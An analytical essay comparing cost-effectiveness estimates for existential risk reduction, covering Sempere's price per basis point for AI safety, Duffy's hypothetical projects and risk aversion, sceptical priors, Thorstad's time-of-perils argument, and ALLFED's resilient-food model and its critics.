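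| Input | Low | High | Geometric midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk removed so far | 0.01% | 2% | 0.14% |
| People in the community | 300 | 10,000 | 1,730 |
| Cost per person per year | $70,000 | $150,000 | $102,000 |
| Average career so far, in years | 3 | 7 | 4.6 |

Multiplying the last three midpoints gives a total cost of about $813 million, and dividing that by 14 basis points gives roughly $57 million per basis point. Sempere's simulation gave a range of $1.8 million to $1.25 billion. The range is so wide mainly because nobody knows how much risk the community has removed. He chose 2% as the upper end for the risk removed because he was confident the true figure was below 5% and thought 2% was a reasonable limit.

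SoGive published its doubts about all four inputs alongside the estimate. It suspected that the community had removed more risk than Sempere allowed for, that the community might be smaller, and that careers so far might be much shorter, each of which would make a basis point cheaper. It also suspected that each person cost more, which would make a basis point more expensive. If the risk removed and the cost per person were both doubled, and the size of the community and the length of careers were both halved, the price would fall to about $14 million.

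The method of averaging matters just as much. The median price in Sempere's simulation is $26.7 million per basis point, but the mean is $93.8 billion. In some simulated cases the community removes almost no risk, and dividing by almost nothing gives an enormous price. He also averaged the inverse, basis points per million dollars, and got 0.136, or about $7.4 million per basis point. A donor with a fixed sum who wants the largest expected reduction in risk should use this last figure, because it weighs each outcome by how much risk the money would remove. However, it also relies most on the optimistic cases.

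All of these prices leave out harm. Sempere counted only the community's positive effects, because he considered technical research relatively harmless. But he notes that people close to the community helped to create DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, whose success attracted imitators with less interest in safety. He suggests that donors could stick to work with little potential for harm, such as research into how AI systems operate internally, or accept some chance that a grant does damage. They might also decide that AI already gets so much attention that a little more makes no difference. This last argument is easier to accept for a new grant than for the $57 million estimate, which covers the community's whole record.

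The next researcher may also achieve less than the average one, because the first few hundred people may have taken the most valuable projects. Sempere answers that MATS selects unusually talented people and is probably at least as cost-effective as the community as a whole. He may be right, but he doesn't measure this. If a new billionaire funded every plausible project in the field, the comparison would also have to be changed or dropped. Sempere considered other benchmarks, including ALLFED, which studies how to feed people after a global disaster, but thought ALLFED's work would be hard to model because its effect depends on other people listening and acting.

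### The invented charity at $40 million

The DNA-screening campaign costs $40 million per basis point. That is about 1/75 of the $3 billion at which Sempere would reject it, but it exceeds the $5.4 million threshold by a factor of about seven.

Some of that shortfall comes from using two different figures for total risk: 5% for the invented charity and 14.5%, the midpoint of Sempere's range, for the threshold. A higher total lowers the charity's cost per unit of risk removed, but it lowers the threshold by the same proportion, so the total doesn't affect the comparison if both use the same figure. The charity's $2 million budget is 0.03% of the field's $6.7 billion, and it removes 0.01% of the total risk, so it is about a third as cost-effective as it would need to be.

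Whether the charity is more cost-effective than AI safety research depends on which summary of the research's estimated price is used. The charity's price of $40 million is lower than the $57 million midpoint but higher than the $26.7 million median. It is about five times the $7.4 million figure, which is the fairest comparison because both prices are based on an expected reduction. But if the research had a 40% chance of doing as much harm as it would otherwise do good, its expected benefit would fall to a fifth and its price would rise to about $37 million, close to the charity's.

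The charity's 1% chance of success was a guess. With the other inputs unchanged, any chance between about 0.013% and 7.4% would leave the charity's price between $5.4 million and $3 billion. Few people who know how laws get passed would feel sure that a particular campaign's chance of success fell outside that range.

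## Whether tiny chances of averting catastrophe can be trusted

The hypothetical DNA-screening campaign looks reasonably cost-effective on average, but it has a 99% chance of achieving nothing. Some donors dislike that kind of bet even when the average is good, and others doubt that anyone can estimate the average.

### Twelve hypothetical projects

In a 2023 report for Rethink Priorities, Laura Duffy addresses both worries by imagining twelve ways to spend $100 million on reducing existential risk. The projects differ in their chance of having any effect, the chance that an effect is good rather than bad, how many basis points of risk they remove if they work, and how much harm they do if they backfire. Duffy sets this harm at 10% to 100% of the possible benefit for the four projects least likely to have an effect, and 10% to 60% for the rest.

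She counts only people who live in the next 120 to 180 years, a period she based on when her own grandchildren or great-great-grandchildren might die. The last column of the table shows the result in years of healthy life per $1,000, including the benefit of averting smaller catastrophes.

| Project | Chance of any effect | Chance an effect is good | Basis points per $1 billion if it works | Expected basis points per $1 billion | Healthy years per $1,000 |
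|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 55% | 0.5–5 | 0.2 | 13 |
| 2 | 20% | 55% | 1–10 | 0.3 | 47 |
| 3 | 90% | 55% | 0.5–5 | 0.8 | 88 |
| 4 | 90% | 90% | 0.5–5 | 1.6 | 188 |
| 5 | 90% | 55% | 1–10 | 1.5 | 200 |
| 6 | 90% | 90% | 1–10 | 3.2 | 374 |
| 7 | 90% | 90% | 5–15 | 7.2 | 844 |
| 8 | 90% | 55% | 5–15 | 3.5 | 422 |
| 9 | 20% | 55% | 50–150 | 6.9 | 806 |
| 10 | 90% | 90% | 50–150 | 72 | 8,525 |
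| 11 | 90% | 90% | 500–1,000 | 567 | 67,125 |
| 12 | 20% | 55% | 500–1,000 | 55 | 6,320 |

For example, at the midpoints of Duffy's ranges, Project 8 reduces risk by 10 basis points per $1 billion if it works and increases it by 3.5 if it backfires. The expected reduction is 0.9 × (0.55 × 10 − 0.45 × 3.5), or about 3.5 basis points per $1 billion.

Duffy considers projects 10 to 12 implausible. Project 7, the best of the others, costs about $139 million per basis point, or about 7 basis points per $1 billion. The invented charity would remove 25 basis points per $1 billion, well above anything she treats as realistic, and a charity that met Sempere's threshold of $5.4 million per basis point would remove 185. She also cites Eli Lifland's estimate that existential risk work saves a present-day life for $125 to $1,250. At 800,000 lives per basis point, that is $100 million to $1 billion per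 basis point, the same as Linch's range.

Duffy compares the projects with buying mosquito nets and with three ways of helping animals: campaigning for cage-free hens, stunning shrimp before slaughter, and reducing ammonia in shrimp farms. To convert animal welfare into human terms, she uses the chance that an animal is sentient and an estimate of how good or bad its experiences can be relative to a human's. Rethink Priorities' estimate for a sentient hen averages 0.29 of the human range. Duffy's more conservative alternative is 0.01 to 0.04.

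The nets produce about 19 healthy years per $1,000, which in expected value beats only project 1. To do ten times as well as the nets, a project has to remove about 1.5 basis points per $1 billion. With Rethink Priorities' weights, the hen campaigns produce 1,132 healthy years per $1,000 and the ammonia work 1,471, more than any project except the three implausible ones. With the lower weights, these figures drop to 73 and 18.5, and projects 3 to 9 beat both. Stunning shrimp produces 38 with Rethink Priorities' weights and 0.5 with the lower ones. A donor choosing between causes therefore needs a view on how much weight to give hens and shrimp. Donors who are only choosing between existential risk charities can ignore this comparison.

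### When the donor dislikes risk

Someone who maximises expected value should be nearly indifferent between projects 7 and 9, even though project 7 has an 81% chance of lowering risk and project 9 has only an 11% chance. Each also has a 9% chance of raising risk, but at the midpoints project 9 would add 55 basis points of risk per $1 billion and project 7 only 3.5. Project 9 would therefore have no net value to a donor who counted harm 2.2 times as heavily as benefit, while the multiplier would have to be about 26 for project 7 to have none.

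Duffy models three kinds of risk aversion. Some donors want their own money to make a difference, so they mark a project down if it averts no catastrophe, and further if it causes one. This standard is hard to meet, because a $100 million grant that lowers the probability of catastrophe by one basis point leaves the outcome unchanged in 9,999 worlds out of 10,000. Other donors give credit for any fall in the probability of catastrophe but put extra weight on the possibility that they are raising it. A third group cares about the state of the world and wants above all to avoid outcomes such as extinction, whoever is responsible.

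The next table converts her results from powers of ten into approximate healthy years per $1,000. Two models represent the wish to make a difference, both with a low level of risk aversion. The column on raising the odds uses the stronger of the two levels she tested, and the last column uses a moderate level.

| | Expected value | Averse to making no difference | Averse to raising the odds | Averse to bad worlds |
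|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project 4 | 188 | 2 or 32 | 130 | 25 |
| Project 7 | 844 | −16 or 100 | 630 | 130 |
| Project 8 | 422 | −130 or −100 | 160 | 60 |
| Project 9 | 806 | −500 or −500 | −400 | 130 |
| Cage-free campaigns, lower weights | 73 | 50 or 50 | 40 | 80 |
| Mosquito nets | 19 | 20 or 16 | 16 | 20 |

For donors who want to make a difference themselves, all seven projects with a 45% chance of backfiring become worse than doing nothing. For donors averse to raising the odds, only projects 1, 2, 9 and 12 become worse than doing nothing, because they combine a high chance of backfiring with a low chance of having any effect. For donors who are moderately averse to bad worlds, no project becomes worse than doing nothing.

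Two of these results do not fit well with Duffy's summary. She says projects that are likely to lower risk can withstand a small to moderate aversion to making no difference, but project 7 is negative in one of the two models. She also says that aversion to bad worlds favours existential risk work over the other causes, yet project 7's lead over nets shrinks from about 44 times to about 6 times.

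The wish to make a difference personally is hard to defend as a rule for charity. If a thousand donors each fund a different project with a small chance of success, many projects may succeed, even though each donor will probably have achieved nothing. Aversion to raising the odds of catastrophe is more reasonable, because backfires may not cancel out across donors. If safety research speeds up dangerous AI, a thousand grants for it could all do harm. This aversion also affects the choice between existential risk charities, since it favours project 7 over project 9 even though their expected prices are almost the same.

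Duffy's figures are lenient towards existential risk work because she assumes that every project is good in expectation and that a backfire never does more harm than a success does good. Critics of Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI would reject both assumptions.

### Pulling an estimate towards a sceptical prior

Holden Karnofsky had made a more general objection in GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011). He was responding partly to people who argued that saving humanity was so valuable that "any imaginable probability of success" made extinction charities the best choice. He objected that they took a rough estimate of expected value literally and ignored what they already knew about how much good an action usually does. He did not object to maximising expected value itself.

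This earlier knowledge is called a prior. Karnofsky's example is a beer-rating site that starts every beer with ten imaginary reviews at the site's average of 3.66 stars. A beer with three five-star reviews, which are probably partly luck, then scores about 3.97, while one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 scores about 4.70.

For charities he used a bell-shaped normal distribution, with mathematics worked out by Amodei. Suppose an average charity scores 0 and the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is 1. An evaluator then estimates that a particular charity scores 10. The adjusted score is an average of the two numbers, each weighted by the inverse of its squared error, which here simplifies to:

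*adjusted score = estimate ÷ (1 + error²)*

| Estimate | Error of the estimate | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 8 |
| 10 | 1 | 5 |
| 10 | 3 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.1 |

The estimate is 10 in each case, but the noisier it is, the less it raises the adjusted score. If the error grows with the estimate, as Karnofsky thought it did for rough calculations, a higher estimate can even produce a lower adjusted score. For example, when the error is as large as the estimate, estimates of 1, 10 and 100 give adjusted scores of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01.

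A donor can avoid this problem by finding independent evidence. In GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry*, Karnofsky showed that several rough estimates deserve much more weight than one. Ten independent estimates of 10, each with an error of 10, would raise the adjusted score to about 0.9, from 0.1 for a single estimate. He warned that cost-effectiveness estimates are rarely independent, because they tend to share data and assumptions. The forum's prices for a basis point have this weakness.

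### How rare excellent charities are

In 2013 steven0461, who also raised careful doubts in the nuclear war thread, posted a long, MIRI-funded reply to Karnofsky on LessWrong. He accepted that donors should adjust noisy estimates, but rejected the premise that extremely good returns are almost impossible before any evidence is considered. Under Karnofsky's normal prior, a charity with a value of 10 is about 10²² times less likely than one with a value of 0, so only overwhelming evidence could convince a donor that a charity is that good.

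Carl Shulman had made a similar point in the comments on GiveWell's second post. Vaccination in poor countries appears to save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical life-saving charity in rich ones, and a normally distributed prior would make that practically impossible. He added a "Charity Doomsday Argument", which says that if humanity is likely to have a long and populous future, then tracking dangerous asteroids was immensely cost-effective. Anyone whose prior rules out immensely cost-effective charities would therefore have to conclude, without any evidence about the future, that humanity has no such future.

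Steven0461 offered a distribution with a thicker tail, in which one charity in a thousand saves at least 1,000 lives per $1 million and one in a million saves at least 100,000. Finding a one-in-a-million charity isn't hopeless, because most of the others aren't trying to do anything similar and a donor can dismiss them at a glance. He also warned that an estimator who lowers a figure because it looks too good has already applied a prior, so a reader who lowers it again counts the same doubt twice.

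Karnofsky had replied to Shulman that a log-normal prior, a bell curve on a scale where each step multiplies the value, was quite defensible. An invented example shows how much the thicker tail matters. Suppose the median existential risk charity costs $1 billion per basis point, and a charity one standard deviation from the median is ten times better or worse. Charity A's estimated cost is $40 million per basis point, with a standard error of a factor of 100. Charity B's is $100 million, with a standard error of a factor of about three.

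| | Estimated price | Median price after adjustment | Price based on expected effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity A | $40 million | $525 million | $63 million |
| Charity B | $100 million | $158 million | $93 million |

Charity B probably costs less per basis point, but Charity A removes more risk in expectation because it has a small chance of being extremely effective. The adjustment therefore affects the choice between existential risk charities, but it doesn't always favour the better-documented one. A donor who chooses A is relying on the far end of a distribution that nobody has measured.

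Steven0461 argued that only extreme scepticism could defeat the case for existential risk work as a whole, using an estimate that AI risk research saved eight lives per dollar. That made it about 10,000 times as cost-effective as international aid, so aid would win only if the estimate had less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right. But eight lives per dollar implies a price of about $100,000 per basis point, far below any price in the later estimates. If the lead over nets is 44 times, as for Duffy's project 7, nets would win if the estimate had less than a 1 in 44 chance of being right and the project was worthless otherwise. Many reasonable people might doubt a paper calculation that much. Steven0461 could restore the larger lead by counting future generations, which he thought made the case much stronger.

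Karnofsky agreed with the reply's main conclusion. He had meant his argument to apply to charities that relied on the size of the stakes without a strong case that they could affect the outcome. He added that ordinary good deeds also indirectly affect the long-term future, and that calculations about extinction tend to leave these effects out. By the end of the exchange, the two disagreed mostly about how strong a charity's case has to be.

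### If the danger never passes

Counting future generations adds much to the value of reducing existential risk only if there are likely to be many of them. In *High risk, low reward* (2023), David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, argued that people who think existential risk is high should expect fewer future generations, and should therefore value reducing this century's risk less than they usually do.

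His simplest model, which he took from Ord, gives every century the same value *v* and the same risk of extinction *r*. The expected value of the future is then *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. If an action cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leaves later centuries alone, its value is:

*value of the action = f × v*

If existential risk is 20% every century, the future is worth four centuries on average. Halving this century's risk raises the chance of surviving it from 80% to 90%, and survival is worth five centuries, so the gain is half a century. If the risk is 2%, survival is worth 50 centuries, but halving the risk raises the chance of survival by only one percentage point, so the gain is again half a century. Even removing all of this century's risk is worth only one century, which is large but far from astronomical.

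A fixed cut in risk, such as one basis point, is worth less when the risk is higher. It is worth 0.05% of a century if the risk is 20% per century, and 0.5% if the risk is 2%. More optimistic assumptions about the future raise the value of cutting risk less than one might expect. If the value of each century grows linearly, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth this century is worth half of the present century. If value grows with the square of time, the same cut is worth 4.5 times the present century. With no growth, cutting the 20% risk by a tenth in every future century at once is worth five-ninths of a century.

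Thorstad thinks the most plausible way to avoid this problem is the "time of perils" hypothesis, that risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives. The figures below use his formula with a risk of 20% per century during the dangerous period and 0.01% per century afterwards.

| Length of the dangerous period | Value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth |
|---|---|
| Forever | 0.1 centuries |
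| 50 centuries | 0.1 centuries |
| 10 centuries | 27 centuries |
| This century only | 200 centuries |

The danger has to end soon, and the risk after that has to be tiny. If the later risk were 1% per century instead of 0.01%, the 200 centuries would shrink to 2. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper describes the hypothesis as fewer than 50 centuries of elevated risk, followed by a risk of less than 1% per century, and reports that Thorstad found three arguments for it unconvincing.

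Commenters on Thorstad's forum post *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* objected to the assumption of constant risk. One found it absurd because even a 0.01% risk per century leaves practically no chance of surviving 10 billion years. The commenter expected a larger and richer civilisation to be harder to destroy and to spend more on safety, and thought a future century could be worth a billion times more than this one. Thorstad replied that humanity's chance of surviving forever stays above zero only if risk keeps falling fast enough indefinitely, and that this would need to be explained. In one model that produces this result, safety research lowers risk exponentially, but at an assumed rate.

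Another commenter argued that a time of perils was no more surprising than the alternatives, because risk must have been low for most of human history. If it is high now, it has already changed once and may well change back. Someone replied with other patterns, such as a steady rise or a random walk, under which risk could easily stay high. I don't find history or these patterns much help, since the risk in question comes mostly from technologies that didn't exist until recently.

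Whoever is right, the argument mostly concerns the choice between existential risk work and other causes. If two charities both cut this century's risk, the value of the future multiplies both results equally and cancels out of the comparison. It affects the comparison only when the charities' effects last for different lengths of time. On the simple model, an institution that removed all risk for five centuries would be worth five times as much as one that did so for a single century. Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation* extends the model to let the persistence of an effect vary. Thorstad's argument also barely changes Duffy's figures, since she counts only the next few generations.

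### Three meanings of "non-trivial"

The sceptic of 2011 asked whether the Singularity Institute could "non-trivially" reduce existential risk. If he meant a large absolute change, almost no single charity could achieve one. Duffy's project 7 spends $100 million to remove about 0.7 basis points of risk, and the invented charity removes 0.05. Even the whole AI safety community has removed only 14 basis points, at Sempere's midpoint. Requiring a large absolute change suits a government or a field with billions to spend, and the period over which risk is measured must be stated. As the *Summary* of Thorstad's *Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk* explains, a small cut in the risk over a very long time can require an enormous cut in the risk per century. For example, raising humanity's chance of surviving the next million years by one basis point requires the average risk to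 fall below about 0.09% per century.

"Non-trivial" can also mean a low cost per basis point. The invented charity achieves far less than project 7 but costs less than a third as much per basis point, so a donor with $2 million should prefer it if both estimates are equally reliable.

Or it can mean an effect that evidence can distinguish from zero. The invented charity fails this test, because watching a campaign fail wouldn't tell anyone whether it had a 1% chance of success or none. Sempere's range for the AI safety community doesn't show whether that field passes, since he chose a lower limit above zero before he calculated anything.

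The sceptic's own figures lead to a different conclusion under each meaning. At a 10% chance of disaster, they imply an effect of 0.9 basis points for the institute, which is tiny in absolute terms. If the institute had needed ten years at about $1.1 million a year to achieve that, the cost would have been roughly $12 million per basis point, less than a third of the invented charity's. But he had no evidence to distinguish the institute's effect from zero.

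## ALLFED and the attempt to model one charity from start to finish

Most of the figures so far describe hypothetical projects or whole fields, but the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED) is one of the few existential risk charities with a published model of its own cost-effectiveness. It studies how to feed people if a nuclear war or a huge volcanic eruption blocks the sun, or if something like a solar storm knocks out electricity and industry. Its main idea is to prepare "resilient foods" that need little sunlight, such as mushrooms grown on wood, protein made by bacteria from natural gas, and sugar made from plant fibre in converted paper mills.

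Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2022) set out the fullest version of the model in *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes*. David Denkenberger co-founded ALLFED, and two of the other three authors also have ties to it. They argue that preventing nuclear war already attracts billions of dollars a year, and that storing enough food for everyone would cost too much and take too long. They cite one estimate that about 90% of the people who survived the war would starve if the sun were blocked for five years. ALLFED wants to do the research and planning beforehand, so that countries could start making resilient foods soon after a disaster.

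### The inputs, one by one

The model covers two kinds of disaster. In one, a full-scale nuclear war between the United States and Russia blocks the sun and farming collapses. In the other, world harvests suddenly fall by about 10%, perhaps because of a regional nuclear war, a crop disease or bad weather on several continents. For each disaster the calculation is roughly:

*benefit = chance per year × years the preparation stays useful × share of humanity's potential lost × share of that loss prevented*

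The authors ran it with two sets of inputs. One set, the survey model, combines Denkenberger's choices with answers from researchers who study global catastrophic risk. Anders Sandberg, a co-author from the Future of Humanity Institute, chose the other set. Each input is a range, and the software drew values from those ranges 32,000 times. The table shows the averages, with the 5th and 95th percentiles in brackets.

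| Input | Survey model | Sandberg's model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of full-scale nuclear war, per year | 0.6% (0.006–2%) | 0.5% (0.02–1.5%) |
| Chance of a 10% fall in harvests, per year | 3% (1–8%) | 0.9% (0.5–1.5%) |
| Potential lost after nuclear war | 42% (1–90%) | 7% (5–10%) |
| Potential lost after a 10% fall in harvests | 13% (0.03–40%) | 0.03% (0.001–0.1%) |
| Share of the nuclear loss that preparation prevents | 30% (3–90%) | 20% (10–50%) |
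| Share of the harvest loss that preparation prevents | 30% (2–70%) | 30% (10–70%) |
| Years the preparation stays useful | 20 (5–50) | 75 (30–150) |
| Cost | $80 million ($26–190 million) | $40 million ($10–100 million) |

The "potential lost" is the share of the value of humanity's future that would disappear, whether through extinction, a collapse without recovery, or survivors with worse values. In expected value, losing 42% of it is the same as a 42% chance of existential catastrophe, so the results can be converted into basis points. steven0461 singled out the same quantity in the 2011 argument about nuclear war, where it was put at 2% to 20%. Sandberg's 7% falls inside that range, and the survey's average is twice its upper end.

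The chance of nuclear war is the input with the best evidence, though that evidence is still weak. The estimate starts from an analysis of how false alarms could lead one side to launch by mistake. An earlier version of the model, in Denkenberger's *Cost-Effectiveness of Foods for Global Catastrophes* (2018), used that analysis unchanged, with an upper end of 7% a year. A commenter pointed out that 7% would mean a nuclear war about every 14 years, which is hard to reconcile with 75 years without one. The 2022 paper takes into account the 47 years without a nuclear war since 1975, when the current warning systems came into use. That lowers the average from about 2% to 0.8%, and further peaceful years built into the model lower it to 0.6%. The survey model still leaves out deliberate attacks and any war with China, so this input may well be too low.

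Multiplying the survey model's averages gives about 150 basis points from nuclear war and 230 from poor harvests for $80 million, or about $210,000 per basis point. Sandberg's averages give 53 basis points, almost all from nuclear war, for $40 million, or about $750,000 per basis point. In the full simulations, the cost per basis point ranges from $50,000 to $50 million in the survey model and from $125,000 to $3.3 million in Sandberg's. Even the pessimistic end of Sandberg's range is below $5.4 million, the price at which Sempere thought donors should give enthusiastically.

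The model also deducts an average of at most 4% for moral hazard, the possibility that a backup food plan makes governments more willing to keep large arsenals. This estimate is based on the 1980s, when research on nuclear winter made a war look about ten times as deadly and arsenals shrank by roughly 20% before the Cold War ended. The model therefore assumes that leaders respond only weakly to such news.

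### The comparison with AI safety

The paper uses AI safety as the comparison because many people in the field consider AI the greatest existential risk. Its model, adapted from the Oxford Prioritisation Project, puts the loss from AI at about 5.4% of humanity's potential and assumes that doubling safety work would prevent 3% of that loss. With 500 researchers in the field, the first extra one does 1.4 times as much as the average of the next 500. Each new researcher also brings in others, so one career adds 2.3 researchers in total. Multiplying these averages gives about 0.1 basis points per career. At $6 million per career, that is about $57 million per basis point, which happens to match Sempere's later midpoint for the AI safety community.

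Dividing $57 million by $210,000 implies that resilient foods are about 270 times as cost-effective as AI safety, but the paper reports a ratio of 20 for the programme as a whole. The difference probably comes from averaging. In a few simulated cases, hardly anyone works on AI safety, so each new researcher achieves an enormous amount, which raises the average for AI safety.

The next table gives the paper's ratios, with the modelled probability that resilient foods are more cost-effective in brackets. The last two columns show the ratios if preparation prevents only a tenth as much damage and everything else stays the same.

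| Money spent on resilient foods | Survey model | Sandberg's model | Survey model, a tenth of the effect | Sandberg's model, a tenth of the effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The next dollar in 2022 | 400 (98%) | 100 (99%) | 40 | 10 |
| Average over the programme | 20 (92%) | 10 (97%) | 2 | 1 |
| The 100 millionth dollar | 6 (84%) | 4 (93%) | 0.6 | 0.4 |

A single tenfold change is enough to put AI safety ahead for the 100 millionth dollar in both models, and to produce a tie for the average dollar in Sandberg's. It doesn't change the ranking for the next dollar. The result also depends on which input changes. A tenfold lower chance of nuclear war would reduce Sandberg's ratios by the same factor, but the survey model's by only about a third, because most of the benefit in that model comes from preparing for poor harvests.

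The paper calls its conclusion robust because AI safety came out ahead only when three inputs in the survey model, or five in Sandberg's, were set to their pessimistic ends at once. However, that test compared the value of the next dollar, where resilient foods have by far their largest lead. That lead depends on assuming logarithmic returns, which make the value of another dollar inversely proportional to the total already spent. In 2022 the total was less than $1 million. If ALLFED had since spent $10 million, the ratios of 400 and 100 would fall to 40 and 10 without any change in its work.

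The AI half of the model is also open to question. It attributes an average of 26% of total existential risk to AI on the grounds that many researchers think AI is the dominant risk, but 26% is low for a dominant risk. Ord's guesses imply 60%. Replacing the paper's 5.4% for AI with his 1 in 10 would nearly halve every ratio in the table.

A companion paper by Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Interventions for Loss of Electricity/Industry*, applies the same method to a loss of electricity. They found 50% to 88% confidence that spending about $40 million on preparations would be more cost-effective than AI safety. Although the low end is only even odds, they too concluded that some money should go to the work immediately.

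### Who supplied the numbers

ALLFED sent its survey to 32 researchers and eight replied. Four of the eight were affiliated with ALLFED, and two had co-written the paper. Their answers supplied the estimates of the potential lost in each disaster and the share of that loss that preparation would prevent. The cost and the number of useful years came from an earlier paper that Denkenberger had co-written.

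The paper acknowledges that ALLFED's people might overestimate both the harm from nuclear war and the value of their own solution. It also acknowledges that the wording of the questions may have pushed answers upwards, since asking for a "percent mitigation" assumes there is some. Denkenberger and colleagues' summary on ALLFED's website omits both caveats, reports a confidence of "at least 84%" and suggests that resilient foods should be a top priority.

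The answers also changed a lot between versions. In 2018, with seven replies, the average loss of potential from nuclear war was 17%. By 2022, with eight, it was 42%. One new respondent couldn't have caused this, because even an answer of 100% would have raised the average only to 27%. Either some of the other answers or the averaging method must have changed. The model's confidence in the 100 millionth dollar rose from about 60% to 84% over the same period.

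The Unjournal, which organises public reviews of research, asked three people to assess the paper. In *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Resilient Foods for Global Catastrophes*, Bates, Hanea and Janzwood gave it overall scores of 40, 80 and 65 out of 100. Alex Bates, who has worked on cost-effectiveness analysis for ten years, was the harshest. He described Sandberg's model as a survey with one respondent, and doubted that one person could be an expert on everything from nuclear war to the cost of farm research. He also suspected that Sandberg knew the survey results beforehand. The authors replied that they hadn't shown him the survey model's inputs.

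Scott Janzwood, a political scientist, was less worried about the conflict of interest. He wrote that people who care enough about a subject to analyse it deeply often stand to gain from the conclusion, and that the authors had disclosed their position. He also disclosed that Sandberg was a friend who had sat on his PhD committee. Janzwood is right that hardly anyone else would have built this model. But a donor can't tell from the authors' disclosure how much the conflict changed the result. Bates had suggested an easy way to check, by rerunning the model without the replies from the authors and ALLFED. With only four respondents left, the new estimate would have been shaky, but it would have shown whether outsiders agreed with the charity.

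Bates also objected that the authors' pessimistic values weren't pessimistic enough. The robustness test stayed within the ranges the authors and respondents had chosen, so it couldn't detect an input whose whole range was wrong.

### Whether anyone would use the plans

The hardest input to defend is the share of the damage that preparation prevents, because it depends on what governments would do in the worst weeks of the crisis. The paper suggests that people who know about resilient foods might reach decision makers, that officials might find the dozen or so papers on the subject, or that journalists might spread the word. All of these are possible, but none has a track record, and each requires communications, transport and some public order to survive the war.

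Respondents nevertheless thought that ALLFED's work so far, on less than $1 million, had prevented 4% of the long-term loss from nuclear war. With the survey model's other averages, that comes to about 20 basis points, compared with Sempere's midpoint of 14 basis points for the entire AI safety community. Sandberg put the share at 0.4%, and his inputs give about 1 basis point, which is more plausible and still very good value for $1 million.

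Bates also thought it absurd on its face that $86 million could remove about 40% of the impact of a full-scale nuclear war, and he noted that the model assumes distribution networks would survive. The authors replied that they had counted only spending before the disaster, and that after it, resilient foods would be cheaper than stored food. They agreed that their cost estimate was probably too low and said they had since raised it.

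He had a different objection to the scenario of a 10% fall in harvests, which supplies more than half of the survey model's benefit. In the model, resilient foods save lives in this scenario by being cheap enough for poor people to buy. If they were cheaper than ordinary food, companies could make large profits by selling them, so some might develop them without a charity's help, which would lower the counterfactual impact of a donation. Denkenberger and colleagues say that existing companies aren't planning for global disasters. That is true of most companies, but it doesn't show what they would do once prices rose.

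The severity of nuclear winter is also disputed. The model assumes smoke would block the sun for five to ten years, but climate scientists disagree about how much soot burning cities would lift high enough to do that. With much less soot, a full-scale war might cut harvests by a tenth instead of ending farming. In Sandberg's model, preparing for a shortfall of that size is worth almost nothing to the long-term future. The estimate that 90% of survivors would starve also assumes no aid or migration, which could lower it, and no further fighting, which could raise it.

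Volcanic eruptions can also block sunlight, which partly answers the doubts about soot. The Centre for Exploratory Altruism Research (CEARCH), which looks for promising causes, considered eruptions a much larger danger than nuclear war as a cause of blocked sunlight. It still rated policy work on blocked sunlight about 30 times as cost-effective as GiveWell's charities. But CEARCH was measuring lives saved, and a programme that saves many lives in a catastrophe may do little to prevent extinction or permanent collapse.

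### Sempere's reworking

Sempere reviewed ALLFED in 2021 in a set of short evaluations of organisations concerned with the long-term future. The 2018 model had given 95% confidence that the next dollar for resilient foods would do more good than one for AI safety. When Sempere put in his own numbers, the model gave 50%. For the whole $100 million, his numbers lowered the confidence from about 80% to 15%, although he thought 15% was probably too low.

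He disagreed most about the chance of cost overruns and about how much ALLFED's work would help if countries used it. He expected changing a large share of humanity's future to be very hard, even in extreme circumstances. He called the original 95% untrustworthy, but thought 50% was pretty good for a sceptic's version and the case for having some organisation in this area was fairly solid.

Denkenberger replied with an example in which there is a 10% chance of nuclear war in the next 30 years, the war would destroy 10% of humanity's potential, and preparation would prevent half of that loss. Preparation would then improve the future by 0.5 percentage points, or 50 basis points. At a cost of $100 million, that is $2 million per basis point. The example shows that ALLFED doesn't need to change a large share of the future to be cost-effective, but it assumes that preparation would prevent half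 of the loss, which is one of the numbers Sempere doubted.

On overruns, Denkenberger said that the budget didn't include building food factories in advance, since countries would convert existing ones after the disaster. ALLFED estimates that relying on stored food would cost about $90 trillion and keep 10% of people alive, while resilient foods at $2.50 per dry kilogram would cost about $20 trillion and keep 97% alive.

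Sempere was less sure about ALLFED itself than about its cause. Some of his colleagues thought its work was poor, and he wanted independent experts to judge it. He reported that ALLFED hadn't answered his questions about its budget and staff. When ALLFED could find no trace of those questions, he said the mistake was probably his, because he had mixed up two web addresses. According to someone at ALLFED, he now respects the organisation more.

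### The comparison in 2026

That remark comes from a 2026 forum comment by one of ALLFED's modellers, responding to a website that uses AI models to help estimate how much good donors do. The site's estimate for AI safety was $1.2 million for each one-in-a-million reduction in existential risk, or $120 million per basis point. The commenter noted that the papers' median for AI safety was $2.5 million per one-in-a-million reduction, or $250 million per basis point, and considered this pretty good agreement.

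The two sides differ far more about food. The site started from an estimate by Marie Buhl of Rethink Priorities, who had spent 15 to 20 hours on a hypothetical pilot project to show that food production could expand quickly in a nuclear winter. She arrived at about $260 million per basis point, with a 70% confidence interval from $2.2 million to $2.7 billion. The site assumed that a donation to an organisation like ALLFED would do a third as much good per dollar, which makes the price about $780 million. Yet in their reply to the Unjournal, the paper's authors gave their median for spending $100 million as two ten-billionths of humanity's potential per dollar. That is $500,000 per basis point. (They converted it to 500 basis points per $1 billion, but the correct figure is 2,000.)

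The two estimates for AI safety differ by a factor of about two, while those for resilient foods differ by a factor of more than 1,500. AI safety is about six times as cost-effective as resilient foods on the site's figures, but resilient foods are 500 times as cost-effective as AI safety on the paper's medians. Buhl's estimate deserves more weight than ALLFED's because she had less at stake, although she revised it after ALLFED's feedback. Even the lowest cost in her interval is more than four times the paper's median.

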